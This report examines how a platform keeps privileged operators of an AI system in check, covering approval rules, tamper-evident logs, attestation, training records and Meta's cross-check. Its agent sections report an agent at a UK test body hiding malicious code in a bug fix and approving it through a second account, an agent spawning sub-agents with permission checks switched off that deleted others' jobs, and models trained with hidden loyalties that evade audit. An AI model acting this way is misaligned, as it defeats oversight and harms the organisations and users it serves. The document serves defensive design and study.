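Adding an approver who wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad changes cuts each person's yearly chance of success to 0.01 per cent. The company's risk falls to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so even a rather careless approver removes about nine-tenths of the risk.

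Much of that gain disappears if a proposer can take a refused change to someone else. With five approvers to try, the change fails only if all five refuse it, which happens 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. The other 41 per cent get through, and the yearly risk returns to about 2 per cent. A team can allow this without noticing, because it is normal to ask a second colleague when the first is busy. Calder can prevent this by having software choose the approver and by showing every later approver the earlier refusals.

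These figures assume that approvers make mistakes independently, which may not be true. Suppose half of each approver's mistakes are shared, so that 5 per cent of bad changes look harmless to everybody, perhaps because the damage depends on a file that no approver sees. Each approver also independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining bad changes, which keeps each approver's overall miss rate at 10 per cent.

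| Rule | Bad changes that pass, independent mistakes | Yearly risk | Bad changes that pass, half the mistakes shared | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, one try | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One approval, up to five tries | 41% | 2.0% | 28% | 1.4% |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 1% | 0.05% | 5.3% | 0.26% |

Shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of adding an approver. A second approver cuts the risk tenfold if the two make mistakes independently, but by slightly less than half if half of their mistakes are shared. However, a requester who tries one approver after another is also less likely to succeed when colleagues judge alike, because they refuse the same requests.

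Collusion also breaks the assumption. If one malicious proposer in five has a friend who will approve anything, 28 per cent of bad changes pass (the 20 per cent that friends approve, plus the tenth of the other 80 per cent that honest approvers miss), and the yearly risk is 1.4 per cent. Training honest approvers until they miss only 1 per cent would still leave the yearly risk at about 1 per cent. Preventing proposers from choosing their approver would reduce it more.

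Calder does not know how often its approvers miss flawed changes, but it can estimate the rate by planting some in the queue, with a safeguard that stops them before release. If approvers pass 3 out of 30, the estimate is 10 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 27 per cent. Some of the planted changes should arrive late on a Friday from a well-liked senior engineer.

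### Second checks in hospitals, audits and software teams

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed thirteen studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence to conclude that double checking produced fewer errors or less harm than single checking. Few of the studies recorded whether the second nurse had checked independently.

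For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses double-checked nearly all of them, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent, meaning that the second nurse worked out the answer without being told it. More than nine in ten were "primed", which means that one nurse shared information that influenced what the other expected to find. The study found no association between double-checking and fewer errors where the rules required it, but errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to.

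Careful nurses probably choose to check more often, so the voluntary result may reflect the nurses more than the method. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to properly test whether independence works. It does show that staff can comply with a rule almost perfectly and still not do what the rule was for. Calder's approvers risk doing the same. An approver who reads "fixes a typo in the refund policy" before opening the change will look for a typo. The form could hide the proposer's reason until the approver has written a sentence describing what the change would do.

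However, nobody in the nursing study was trying to deceive the person checking. Fraud cases come closer to malice. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collected 1,921 cases from its members for *Occupational Fraud 2024*. They judged the main weakness to be a lack of internal controls in about a third of the cases and an override of existing controls in about a fifth. Median losses were larger where several people had acted together. This is consistent with collusion defeating separated duties, but large schemes may just need more people. The cases include only frauds that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many a second signature deterred.

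In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a vast number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency, which then announced a programme of reforms. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of the reforms that concerned privileged access, including a rule that two people must be present in data centres and machine rooms. The agency had fully or partly carried out four and had not effectively carried out the other three. Staff did not consistently lock the server racks. The agency had also not effectively reduced its number of privileged users, and it could not document how many it had started with. The audit did not measure whether two-person access prevents leaks, but it does suggest that announcing such a rule is easier than carrying it out, even for a well-resourced agency that had recently suffered a major leak.

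Second approvals also take time. DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals, reported in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* that organisations requiring approval by a manager or board outside the team were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a group defined partly by slow delivery. It found no evidence that this more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends review by a colleague while the work is under way, which still prevents people from approving their own changes.

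DORA's results come from a survey, which cannot rule out that organisations adopt heavy approval because their software is fragile. The results also concern changes that break things, which a hidden line favouring a friend's shop would not do. Still, an outside board that knows little about the code is likely to miss such a line. A teammate would understand the code better but may be the proposer's friend. The sensible compromise for Calder is to have software pick an approver who knows the system but is outside the proposer's immediate team. The company can keep the slower m-of-n rule for weights and permissions, which change less often than prompts.

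### AI agents as requesters and reviewers

An agent that proposes a change is acting for whoever gave it the task. If Ruiz asks Calder's coding agent to edit the prompt and then approves the edit, the log lists two names even though only Ruiz made a decision. The release program should treat the person behind the agent as the proposer and reject that person's approval.

An agent can also cause a bad change without write access. In March 2026, Futurism reported that an engineer at Meta had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said that no user data was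 mishandled, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer would have avoided the problem by doing other checks.

If Meta's account is right, tighter limits on what the agent could change would not have helped, because a person made the change. Requiring a second person to approve any widening of data access would have applied whether a person or the agent suggested it. Limits on the agent would have mattered more at Amazon. Futurism also reported that an in-house AI coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025 through erroneous changes, including deleting an entire coding environment. In March 2026 Amazon's leaders acknowledged that AI-assisted changes were disrupting its online shop and promised more oversight.

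A senior engineer's sign-off, the obvious form of oversight, becomes less reliable as the number of changes grows. Someone with two hours a day for reviews can spend twelve minutes on each of ten changes. If agents raise the number to sixty, each gets two minutes, and the miss rate will rise above the 10 per cent used in the earlier calculation.

Anthropic has seen something similar among its own staff, who can inspect its coding agent's commands before they run. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because people stop being careful when the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the agent to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. The company gave no miss rate, but it had little reason to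 exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic has added AI reviewers to compensate. In 2025 it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and where a person had approved an earlier version. By February 2026 another Claude model was examining agents' actions after they happened. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it covered at least a tenth of code edits and commands. It caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks, and 98 to 100 per cent in two smaller sets. In real use it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, a third step summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the model that raises the alarms but not the filter that discards them, so the catch rate of the whole chain is unknown. This review also cannot replace an approval, because it happens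 after the command has run.

Monitoring coverage has also been a weak point. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August risk report in which an employee not covered by monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent's permissions should not grow when it delegates, and any agent it starts should face the same approvals.

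An agent can also approve its own change through a second account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one cyber-attack exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access and the normal safeguards removed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, submitted it, and then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. The testers had set up conditions that no company should reproduce, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen at work, but it does show that approval from a second account doesn't prove that a second reviewer was involved. Calder's release program should accept approvals only from accounts tied to a named person's physical key, or from a reviewing model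 that the proposing agent can neither start nor instruct.

By the same reasoning, two copies of one model count as one reviewer whenever a single cause could make both approve the same bad change. Copies share their weights, so they share every blind spot from training and any loyalty that someone has planted. If Calder's model had a hidden preference like the one Lamerton and Roger trained into theirs, a hundred copies would probably all approve a change that served it. Giving the copies different instructions may broaden what they look for, but it does not remove the preference. A model from another developer is a better second reviewer, though the two models may have learned from much of the same data, and one engineer who writes the instructions for both can mislead both.

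A second copy may still catch a slip that the first made by chance, because models' answers vary from run to run. Calder can measure how much it adds by giving both copies the same 200 planted bad changes. Suppose each misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, about 2 changes would get past both. If 18 get past both, the second copy has caught only 2 of the 20 that the first missed, and the release program should count their two approvals as one.

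## Make changes visible and records hard to alter

Even after Calder takes log access away from the staff who also grant permissions, somebody still has to keep the log, and both that person and the cloud provider's administrators can alter it. Calder therefore needs a log that none of them can change unnoticed. Someone also has to read it, because even a perfect log would not have helped anyone notice the midnight line about the friend's shop if nobody opened it.

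### Colleagues, auditors and the public

Colleagues know what the prompt should contain and are the most likely to recognise an odd line. Everyone at Calder with production access should therefore get a notice of each change within minutes, showing the old and new text side by side. Calder can send the notice to fewer people for a few changes, such as a filter aimed at an attack in progress.

Auditors, who may be an internal team, an outside firm or a regulator, check the work of people they do not report to. They need everything colleagues see, plus the refused proposals, the full test results and the log itself. They also have to choose which entries to examine, since a company that picked the sample could leave out the bad ones. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the EU's AI Office part of this information, even if the public does not see it. According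 to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), companies that sign must report the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse.

Members of the public cannot judge the code, but there are many of them and few work for the company. They need the text of the prompt, the date and reason for each change, and evidence that a second person took part in the approval. They do not need employees' names, and publishing those could expose staff to harassment.

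### One completed record

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that deployment logs state who approved a release, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Those fields suit a prompt change too. This is the record of Ruiz's edit about the withdrawn medicine, here called medicine X:

| Field | What colleagues and auditors see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,812; approved 3 March, 14:05; live 14:06 | The same |
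| Part changed | System prompt of the public chatbot | The same |
| Old and new text | Both in full; one new sentence, "Do not recommend medicine X" | The same |
| Proposer | Ruiz, who wrote the text herself without an AI agent | Engineer 17 |
| Reason | The regulator withdrew medicine X on 2 March | The same |
| Expected effect | No recommendations of medicine X; other medical answers unchanged | The same |
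| Tests | 60 questions put to a test copy, with all the answers | The number of questions and the result |
| Reviewer and approver | Osei (engineering) and Lind (policy); software chose both; no earlier refusals | Engineer 9 and Policy 3; no earlier refusals |
| How to undo it | Restore the text from entry 4,790 | Nothing |
| Check after release | Haddad found at 14:20 that the live text matched, and read 50 answers | The result |

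The proposer has to write down a change's expected effect before the release, because afterwards they could describe whatever happened as what they had intended. If the record replaces names with fixed codes such as "Engineer 17", outsiders can notice that the same two people keep approving each other's changes without learning who they are. When an agent drafts a change, the record should include the instruction that the proposer gave it. The record should also include refused proposals, so that an auditor can see which were resubmitted to a different approver.

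### Hashes, chains and trees

A tamper-evident log lets its readers detect any later deletion or alteration of an entry. It cannot stop someone from altering the file.

Such logs rely on hashes, which are checksums designed to resist forgery. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns any text or file into a string of 32 bytes. Any edit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. If Calder's auditor writes down the hash of a record today, she can check next year that the record hasn't changed without keeping a copy of it.

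In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, the log keeper computes each entry's hash from its text and the hash of the entry before it. The latest hash therefore depends on everything in the log. If a security manager deletes entry 500, the hash stored with entry 501 no longer matches the one computed from its text and the hash of entry 499. He can recompute that hash and all the later ones, but then the last hash changes too, and anyone who wrote down the old one will see the difference.

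Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data because the auditor has to recompute every link between the entry in question and the latest hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reported that proving a randomly chosen event belonged to a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB with a chain, while their tree-based prototype needed only 3 KB.

Their design starts from a structure called a Merkle tree. The log keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the tree head. Take a log of four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d. Writing H for the hash function and | for joining two strings,

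p = H(a | b), q = H(c | d), head = H(p | q).

Changing any entry changes its own hash, the hash of its pair and the head.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends the auditor the entry and two hashes, d and p. She hashes the entry to get c, hashes c and d together to get q, and then hashes p and q together. If the result equals the head she already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as she received it. This is an inclusion proof, and she doesn't need to see any other entry to check it.

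Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes (the base-2 logarithm, rounded up). A million is between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The documentation of Quipu-Log, a program for audit logs, gives the same figures. Sending the hashes of all million entries would take 32 MB.

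The auditor must also check that the keeper has only ever added to the log. Suppose she holds the head of the four-entry log and three more entries have arrived since. The keeper sends her one hash that covers entries 5 to 7. She combines her old head with it, and if the result equals the new head, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) works through this consistency proof and some more complex ones. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes, because the old tree does not appear intact within the new one. A proof never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

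The logging takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Calder's chatbot answers about 35 messages a second on average, so the company could log a hash of every answer as well as every action by its fifty operators.

### What the proofs leave open

An inclusion proof doesn't show whether an entry is true. If Ruiz gives a false reason for a change, the tree preserves it, but she can't replace it with a more convincing one when people later question the change.

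The proofs also cannot show that operators logged everything they did. An engineer who edits a file directly and writes no entry leaves no gap in the tree. Calder can mostly fix this by having its servers load a prompt only if it comes with a valid inclusion proof. Anyone who wanted to run an unlogged prompt would then have to alter the servers' software too.

A log can also stop. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without telling anyone. A reader who sees no new entries cannot tell whether nothing changed or the log broke. Calder should have the log add an entry every day, even if only to record that nobody changed anything.

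A dishonest keeper could also maintain two trees, showing colleagues a log that includes last night's change and the auditor one that omits it. Each tree passes every proof against its own head, so neither reader notices anything until they compare heads. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their auditing this way and that its users therefore have to trust it. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* also points out that a keeper who holds the only copies of the old heads can alter an entry, recompute the whole tree and present the result as the original.

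Outside witnesses guard against both tricks. A witness is an organisation that receives each new head, demands a consistency proof from the last head it saw, and signs the new one if the proof holds. Calder could send its heads to its audit firm, a large customer and a university. A head is 32 bytes of random-looking data, so the witnesses would learn nothing about Calder's business. Staff and auditors would accept a head only if at least two of the three witnesses had signed it, so a keeper would need dishonest witnesses or stolen keys to get two different trees accepted. Crosby and Wallach similarly assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and want whoever adds an event to pass the resulting head to auditors immediately.

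Timing matters because witnesses protect only the entries they have already covered. If Calder sends out heads once an hour, a keeper can add an entry at ten past and remove it at half past without leaving a trace, unless the person who made the entry kept a receipt. Somebody also has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach hold that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit an entry.

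### Certificate Transparency

The public web has used logs like these for years. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file showing that the server belongs to the bank. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. They are privileged operators because a browser will generally accept a certificate from any authority it trusts, even if the site's owner never asked for it. In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

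Certificate Transparency was the response. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates issued for their domains. If a log issues a receipt but later cannot prove that it included the certificate, the receipt is evidence that the log misbehaved.

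The system detects bad certificates but does not prevent them, and detection can be slow. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs throughout, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out. Its staff misjudged the first two reports and acted on the third.

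Cloudflare runs such logs itself and sells customers alerts about them. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it admitted three failures. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not filtered them well enough for staff to keep up, so it had left them off for some of its domains. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not require proof that a certificate was logged, so Fina could have skipped the logs.

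Certificate Transparency works because of two things that AI platforms lack. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, and each web address has an owner with a reason to watch for misuse of its name. A chatbot answers its users whether or not anybody logged its prompt. Calder's business customers might watch their own settings, but nobody outside the company owns the public chatbot's prompt, so Calder would have to pay somebody to read the log. It would also have to keep the alerts few enough that the reader doesn't switch them off.

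### What AI companies publish

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and promised to log its changes to them. The published text does not apply to customers who reach Claude through their own software, and in 2025 it left out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these changes, used the archive to compare the prompts of two successive Claude models. To make this easier, he had a coding agent turn the archive into a series of file versions in Git, the version-control program GitHub relies on, with dates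 he acknowledged were fake. Git accepts whatever date the user supplies, so a company could backdate its own history just as easily. The dates in a public repository can therefore be trusted only as far as copies kept by outsiders confirm them.

xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after the unauthorised change that month. The repository has let outsiders follow some edits closely. In July 2025, after Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit. The same month also produced the best evidence that the repository was incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that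 sentence in the published history and did not find it. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to have each new prompt published automatically.

It is less clear whether the repository has stayed current. xAI still listed it as public in 2026, but Willison wrote that year that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's repository or stopped counting it.

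OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority, and readers can compare dated versions. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's Constitution. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) commits the company to updating the public text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version. People may therefore use a model for up to three months before they can read its current rules.

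Behaviour rules describe what a company intends, so they cannot reveal a secret line in a prompt, but they do let users hold the company to that intention. If Calder promises in its rules that its chatbot will give neutral advice about shops, a user who notices the chatbot pushing one shop can report a breach. Without the rules, Calder could reply that it had intended this.

### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

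Calder can publish one prompt file and run another. This could happen by accident, because the prompt file is only one source of the model's instructions and the software may send different versions to different users. A tamper-evident log of the published file would prove what Calder published and when, but not that its servers use that file.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt doesn't settle the matter either. In July 2025 a subscriber asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive model at the time, for its system prompt. It refused, citing its instructions. Willison first reported this as deliberate concealment. He later added that a display fault might have been the cause, and that text resembling the prompt might have come from a web search the model had run. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell what had happened.

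Remote attestation can help outsiders check what software a server is running. The chip's maker builds in a secret key that never leaves the chip. As the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs. When an outsider sends a random number, the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hashes. The fresh number shows that the answer is not a recording, and a certificate from the maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The outsider then knows the hash of the running software, which is useful only if someone can find out what that software does. A public log of software makes this possible, provided that researchers can also obtain and examine the software.

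Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, combines the two. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone:

1. Apple enters the hash of each version of the server software in a public append-only log, and releases the software for researchers to inspect.
2. When a server starts, its security chip measures the software and vouches for an encryption key that belongs to that server.
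3. The phone obtains the signed measurements of the servers that might handle its request. It checks that the hardware is genuine and that the log contains the software.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If a check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The request passes through a relay that another company runs and that hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for Apple to steer one chosen person to a special server.

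Step 4 serves the same purpose as browser checks in Certificate Transparency. An Apple engineer who wanted to run a secret version of the software would have to enter it in the log, where researchers could find it, because phones would refuse to use an unlogged version. Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, have similar designs.

These services exist mainly to keep users' requests private. To prove which prompt is in use, Calder would also have to write server software that loads prompts only from its public log, and then attest to that software. Users' apps would have to check the attestation and stop if the check failed.

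Anthropic has worked on a related problem, checking which weights produced an answer. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's concern that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began to sign all text passing between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic runs the check on itself, so outsiders still have to trust the company's report of the result. Confirming the weights also doesn't rule out that they received the wrong prompt.

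Attestation moves trust to the chip's maker, which could certify a false key and make any machine pass. In Apple's case, the same company makes the chip, writes the software and runs the service. The hardware also has to withstand an attacker who can handle the machine, as a cloud provider's administrators can, which is partly why Crosby and Wallach preferred proofs to trusted hardware. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some commercial processors. Attestation is still a considerable improvement on a company's word, since faking an attestation takes much more skill than editing a web page.

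### Changes made by training

A hash of the weights cannot show what a change to them does, so the record has to cover how the weights were produced. Banerjee and Aarne describe a complete provenance record that might hold, for every training step, the weights before and after, the data used, the settings, the random numbers and several intermediate results. They expect storage to be the obstacle. If Calder's model has 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each, one snapshot takes 200 GB, and a training run of 100,000 steps would fill 20 million GB with weights alone.

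Hashes of all those snapshots would take only 3.2 MB. Calder could use them to prove that a given file is the model as it stood at step 40,000, but not to restore a deleted file. A sensible compromise is to keep every thousandth snapshot, which takes 20,000 GB, along with the settings and a hash of the data for each step. An investigator could then rerun the training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. Banerjee and Aarne caution that training does not run identically twice, so a small mismatch would not prove tampering.

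They also want developers to sign each saved version of the model together with its data sources, settings and test results. A server can check the signature before loading the weights and detect whether anyone has swapped the file since it was signed. This check doesn't protect against an insider who tampered with the training data earlier, because the company will then sign the tampered model. Developers therefore also need to record the source of each data item and every filter staff applied to it. If a model wrote the text, the record should identify that model. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, one model passed a trait to another through data that had no apparent connection with the trait, when both came from the same base model.

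Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work under a goal called "eyes on everything", with a target date of 1 January 2027. One aim is to tell whether insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. The goal was still open in the roadmap of 19 October 2026, and the roadmap's summary of the goal does not commit the company to outside witnesses. Without witnesses, whoever runs the central store could rewrite the records, and keeping them all in one place gives that person more power.

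On the same date, Anthropic retired a narrower check, a review of a representative sample of its later training data and rewards against the Constitution. The company said the review had found nothing that its existing processes were not already catching, and that a recent rerun also flagged nothing. This could mean that the data were clean or that the review was weak. Testing the review on planted bad examples would help to tell which. Readers know about the decision because Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes to its goals, with reasons, and archives the old wording. The list includes changes as small as the correction of a mistyped deadline.

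#### What auditors need to see

Good records of a model's training also help auditors. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors who had the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors work under the same restriction.

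One team's failure is weak evidence, and a larger test gave more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it did not disclose when asked. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals could help, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model. Models that learned the behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that learned it from specially written documents, and further training not to disclose the behaviour made auditing harder still.

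The two results are compatible if the training data helped the successful teams more than the weights did. The first experiment can't show which helped more, because those teams had both. Lamerton and Roger's audits support this explanation, since inspecting the data exposed a planted loyalty that questioning had missed. For Calder, this means giving auditors the training data and its history first, and the weights as well if they have the tools to use them.

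Auditors also need to be independent of anyone the model might secretly favour. Dillingham and colleagues observe that every US institution that can now evaluate frontier models for government use belongs to the executive branch, which also awards contracts to the developers and controls export licences. Such an institution would have good reason to check for secret loyalty to China or the developer, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president. They propose a technical team that answers to Congress. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund them and protect their independence.

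### How much to keep secret

Some secrecy protects users. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hiding how a developer filters its training data, because an attacker who understands the filters can write material that gets past them. They would also divide this knowledge between teams so that no insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who know the filters. Those people are also the ones whose changes most need checking.

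Secrecy about system prompts is harder to justify. Anthropic's practice suggests that a company can publish most of a prompt without obvious harm. A prompt that is safe only if nobody reads it is also fragile, because users often get chatbots to reveal their instructions. Publishing the exact settings of a filter against weapons advice, however, would help the people the filter is meant to stop and tell ordinary users little.

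The company can often disclose to some people what it hides from others. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A false claim about security would be hard to get past thousands of employees. But because they work for the company, their silence gives outsiders only limited evidence that its claims are true.

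Calder can add sealed entries to its public log, which keep details secret for a time but prevent it from changing them later. If it tightens a filter during an attack, for example, it publishes the date, the part of the platform affected and a hash of the full record combined with a random number, so that nobody can find the text by hashing guesses. Ninety days later it publishes the record and the random number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. Personal data must be handled differently, because the company may have to delete them permanently. Crosby and Wallach's design allows a log keeper to remove old entries under rules agreed in advance and still prove that nothing else has been removed.

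An operator with something to hide will also request seals and cite security as the reason. The person who requests a seal should therefore not be able to grant it, and the auditor should be able to open any sealed entry at once. Suppose Calder seals 40 entries in a year and two of them conceal misuse. If the auditor opens ten at random, she has a 44 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two, and if she opens twenty, the chance is 76 per cent. With only 40 entries, she can read them all instead of sampling.

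## Give reasons for decisions and apply the rules alike

Calder's log can prove that the policy team suspended a small customer for sending spam on 9 March. It has no entry for a larger customer that sent just as much spam and kept its account, because nobody logs a suspension that did not happen. Even if both cases were logged accurately, the entries would not show whether the difference in treatment was fair, which depends on the team's reasons and on how it treats other customers in the same position.

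Privileged staff can favour or punish a customer without changing any code. They can suspend an account or decline to, and they can cut off a company that competes with their own. They can also reduce safeguards for one customer, for instance by switching off a filter, or waive a usage rule such as a limit on automated messages. Any of these decisions may be justified. A hospital may need answers about drug doses that the public filter blocks, but the settings would look the same if the exemption had gone to the chief executive's friend.

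### What a reviewable decision records

A reviewable decision is one recorded with its rule, facts and reasons, so that someone else can check it and reverse it. The idea comes from *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which covers decisions that organisations make with the help of machine learning. The paper defines reviewability as keeping the technical and organisational records needed to assess a system, its context and its outputs against the law or any other standard. It takes this approach from English administrative law, which courts developed to check human officials, so the approach suits Calder's policy team as well as its software.

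Judges in that tradition mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, get the facts right, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues point out that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Reasons alone would be a poor safeguard, since staff can write them afterwards to suit the outcome. The record therefore needs both the reasons and the evidence staff had at the time, which is harder to invent.

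For the customer that Calder suspended on 9 March, the record should contain:

- the decision, with its start and end dates
- the rule, in the wording that applied that day
- the facts, such as 41,000 unsolicited messages on 7 and 8 March, with their source and whether software or a person raised the alarm
- the customer's own explanation, if it gave one
- the reasons why these facts break the rule and why a warning would not have been enough
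- earlier cases like this one, and their outcomes
- who decided, who approved, and who else tried to influence the decision, including executives and sales staff
- when and how Calder told the customer, and how the customer can appeal.

The record has to list attempts to influence the decision, because the evidence about spam, for example, won't show that an executive phoned about the case. The team should also complete a record when it looks into a complaint or an alarm and decides to do nothing, so that its lenient decisions are visible too.

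Cobbe and colleagues want the recorded information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use it. They warn that too much information can hide as much as too little does. A suspended customer needs a page in plain language, while the person who hears its appeal needs the whole file.

### Meta's cross-check programme

The best-documented case of separate treatment comes from social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, normally removes a post once software or a reviewer finds that it breaks the rules. In 2013 it introduced a system, now called cross-check, that kept certain users' posts online while more staff reviewed them. According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the purpose was to prevent action against posts that break no rule.

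Meta's cross-check lists addressed a real problem. The company was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have left a million mistakes. Some of its mistakes silenced journalists reporting on armed groups. But the lists grew with few controls, and until September 2020 most employees could add a name. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* puts the total at about 660,000 users and entities (pages, groups and other accounts) in October 2021.

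Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents about the programme, and the Wall Street Journal reported on them in September 2021. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that the programme served business interests more directly than the human rights Meta had invoked. One factor in deciding whom to list was the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with a mistake.

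A listed user's post could go through five reviews before Meta acted on it, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer found the post harmless. Each extra review adds another chance of a mistaken clearance, as happens when a proposer tries one approver after another. If each of four later reviewers independently clears 10 per cent of violating posts by mistake, 34 per cent of those posts stay up, even if no reviewer means to favour the user.

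The reviews were also slow. Meta told the Board that they took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Most views of a post come soon after it goes up, so a late removal achieves little. The Board cites press reports that a Brazilian football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, which drew 56 million views before Meta removed them more than a day later. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

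Listed users also had better access to exceptions. Only specialised staff could grant some of these, such as letting a violating post stay up because it was newsworthy. Cross-check sent these staff about 0.01 per cent of all content flagged for enforcement, but Meta could not remove any listed user's post until it had reached them. The Board therefore called it misleading to claim that the same policies applied to everyone.

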